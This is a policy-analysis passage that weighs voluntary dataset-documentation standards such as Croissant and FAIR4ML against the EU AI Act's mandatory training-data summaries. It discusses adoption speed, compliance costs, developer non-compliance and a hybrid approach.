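Supporters of voluntary standards can argue that they spread faster than laws. Croissant launched in March 2024 and reached 700,000 datasets in less than two years. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the AI Office could not enforce the training-data summary until two years later. A voluntary vocabulary can also grow a few terms at a time, as Schema.org's did when publishers and search engines asked for more. The EU, by contrast, drafted its final template in private, so Blankvoort and colleagues struggled to work out why it included some fields and left out others.

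Voluntary standards may also cost companies less. ONC expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion in compliance costs (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). That figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the source attributes cost. Publishers can leave a voluntary field blank, while a law may make thousands of companies fill in a field that ends up unread.

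Critics can reply that voluntary standards are quick and cheap partly because they leave out the difficult facts. Croissant spread through automatically generated records that contain little information about bias or consent. In the EU, the major developers did not publish their training data summaries during the year in which they faced no penalty. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that if smaller developers can do the work, rich laboratories can too. This answers complaints about paperwork well, but it is a weaker answer to fear of lawsuits, because the small developers with good summaries generally had less to hide.

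There is little evidence so far that the EU's rules have kept models off the market. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases. Data-protection law seemed to be a bigger obstacle. But the paper's data ended before enforcement began, so it can't show what companies will do when they face fines.

A law could require a list of training sources and leave the format to a voluntary standard such as FAIR4ML, which already has a field for linking a model to its datasets. Hosting platforms could then check automatically whether the list exists and display it beside the model. This would solve much of the search problem that Blankvoort and colleagues describe, but someone would still have to decide whether a vague entry meets the requirement.
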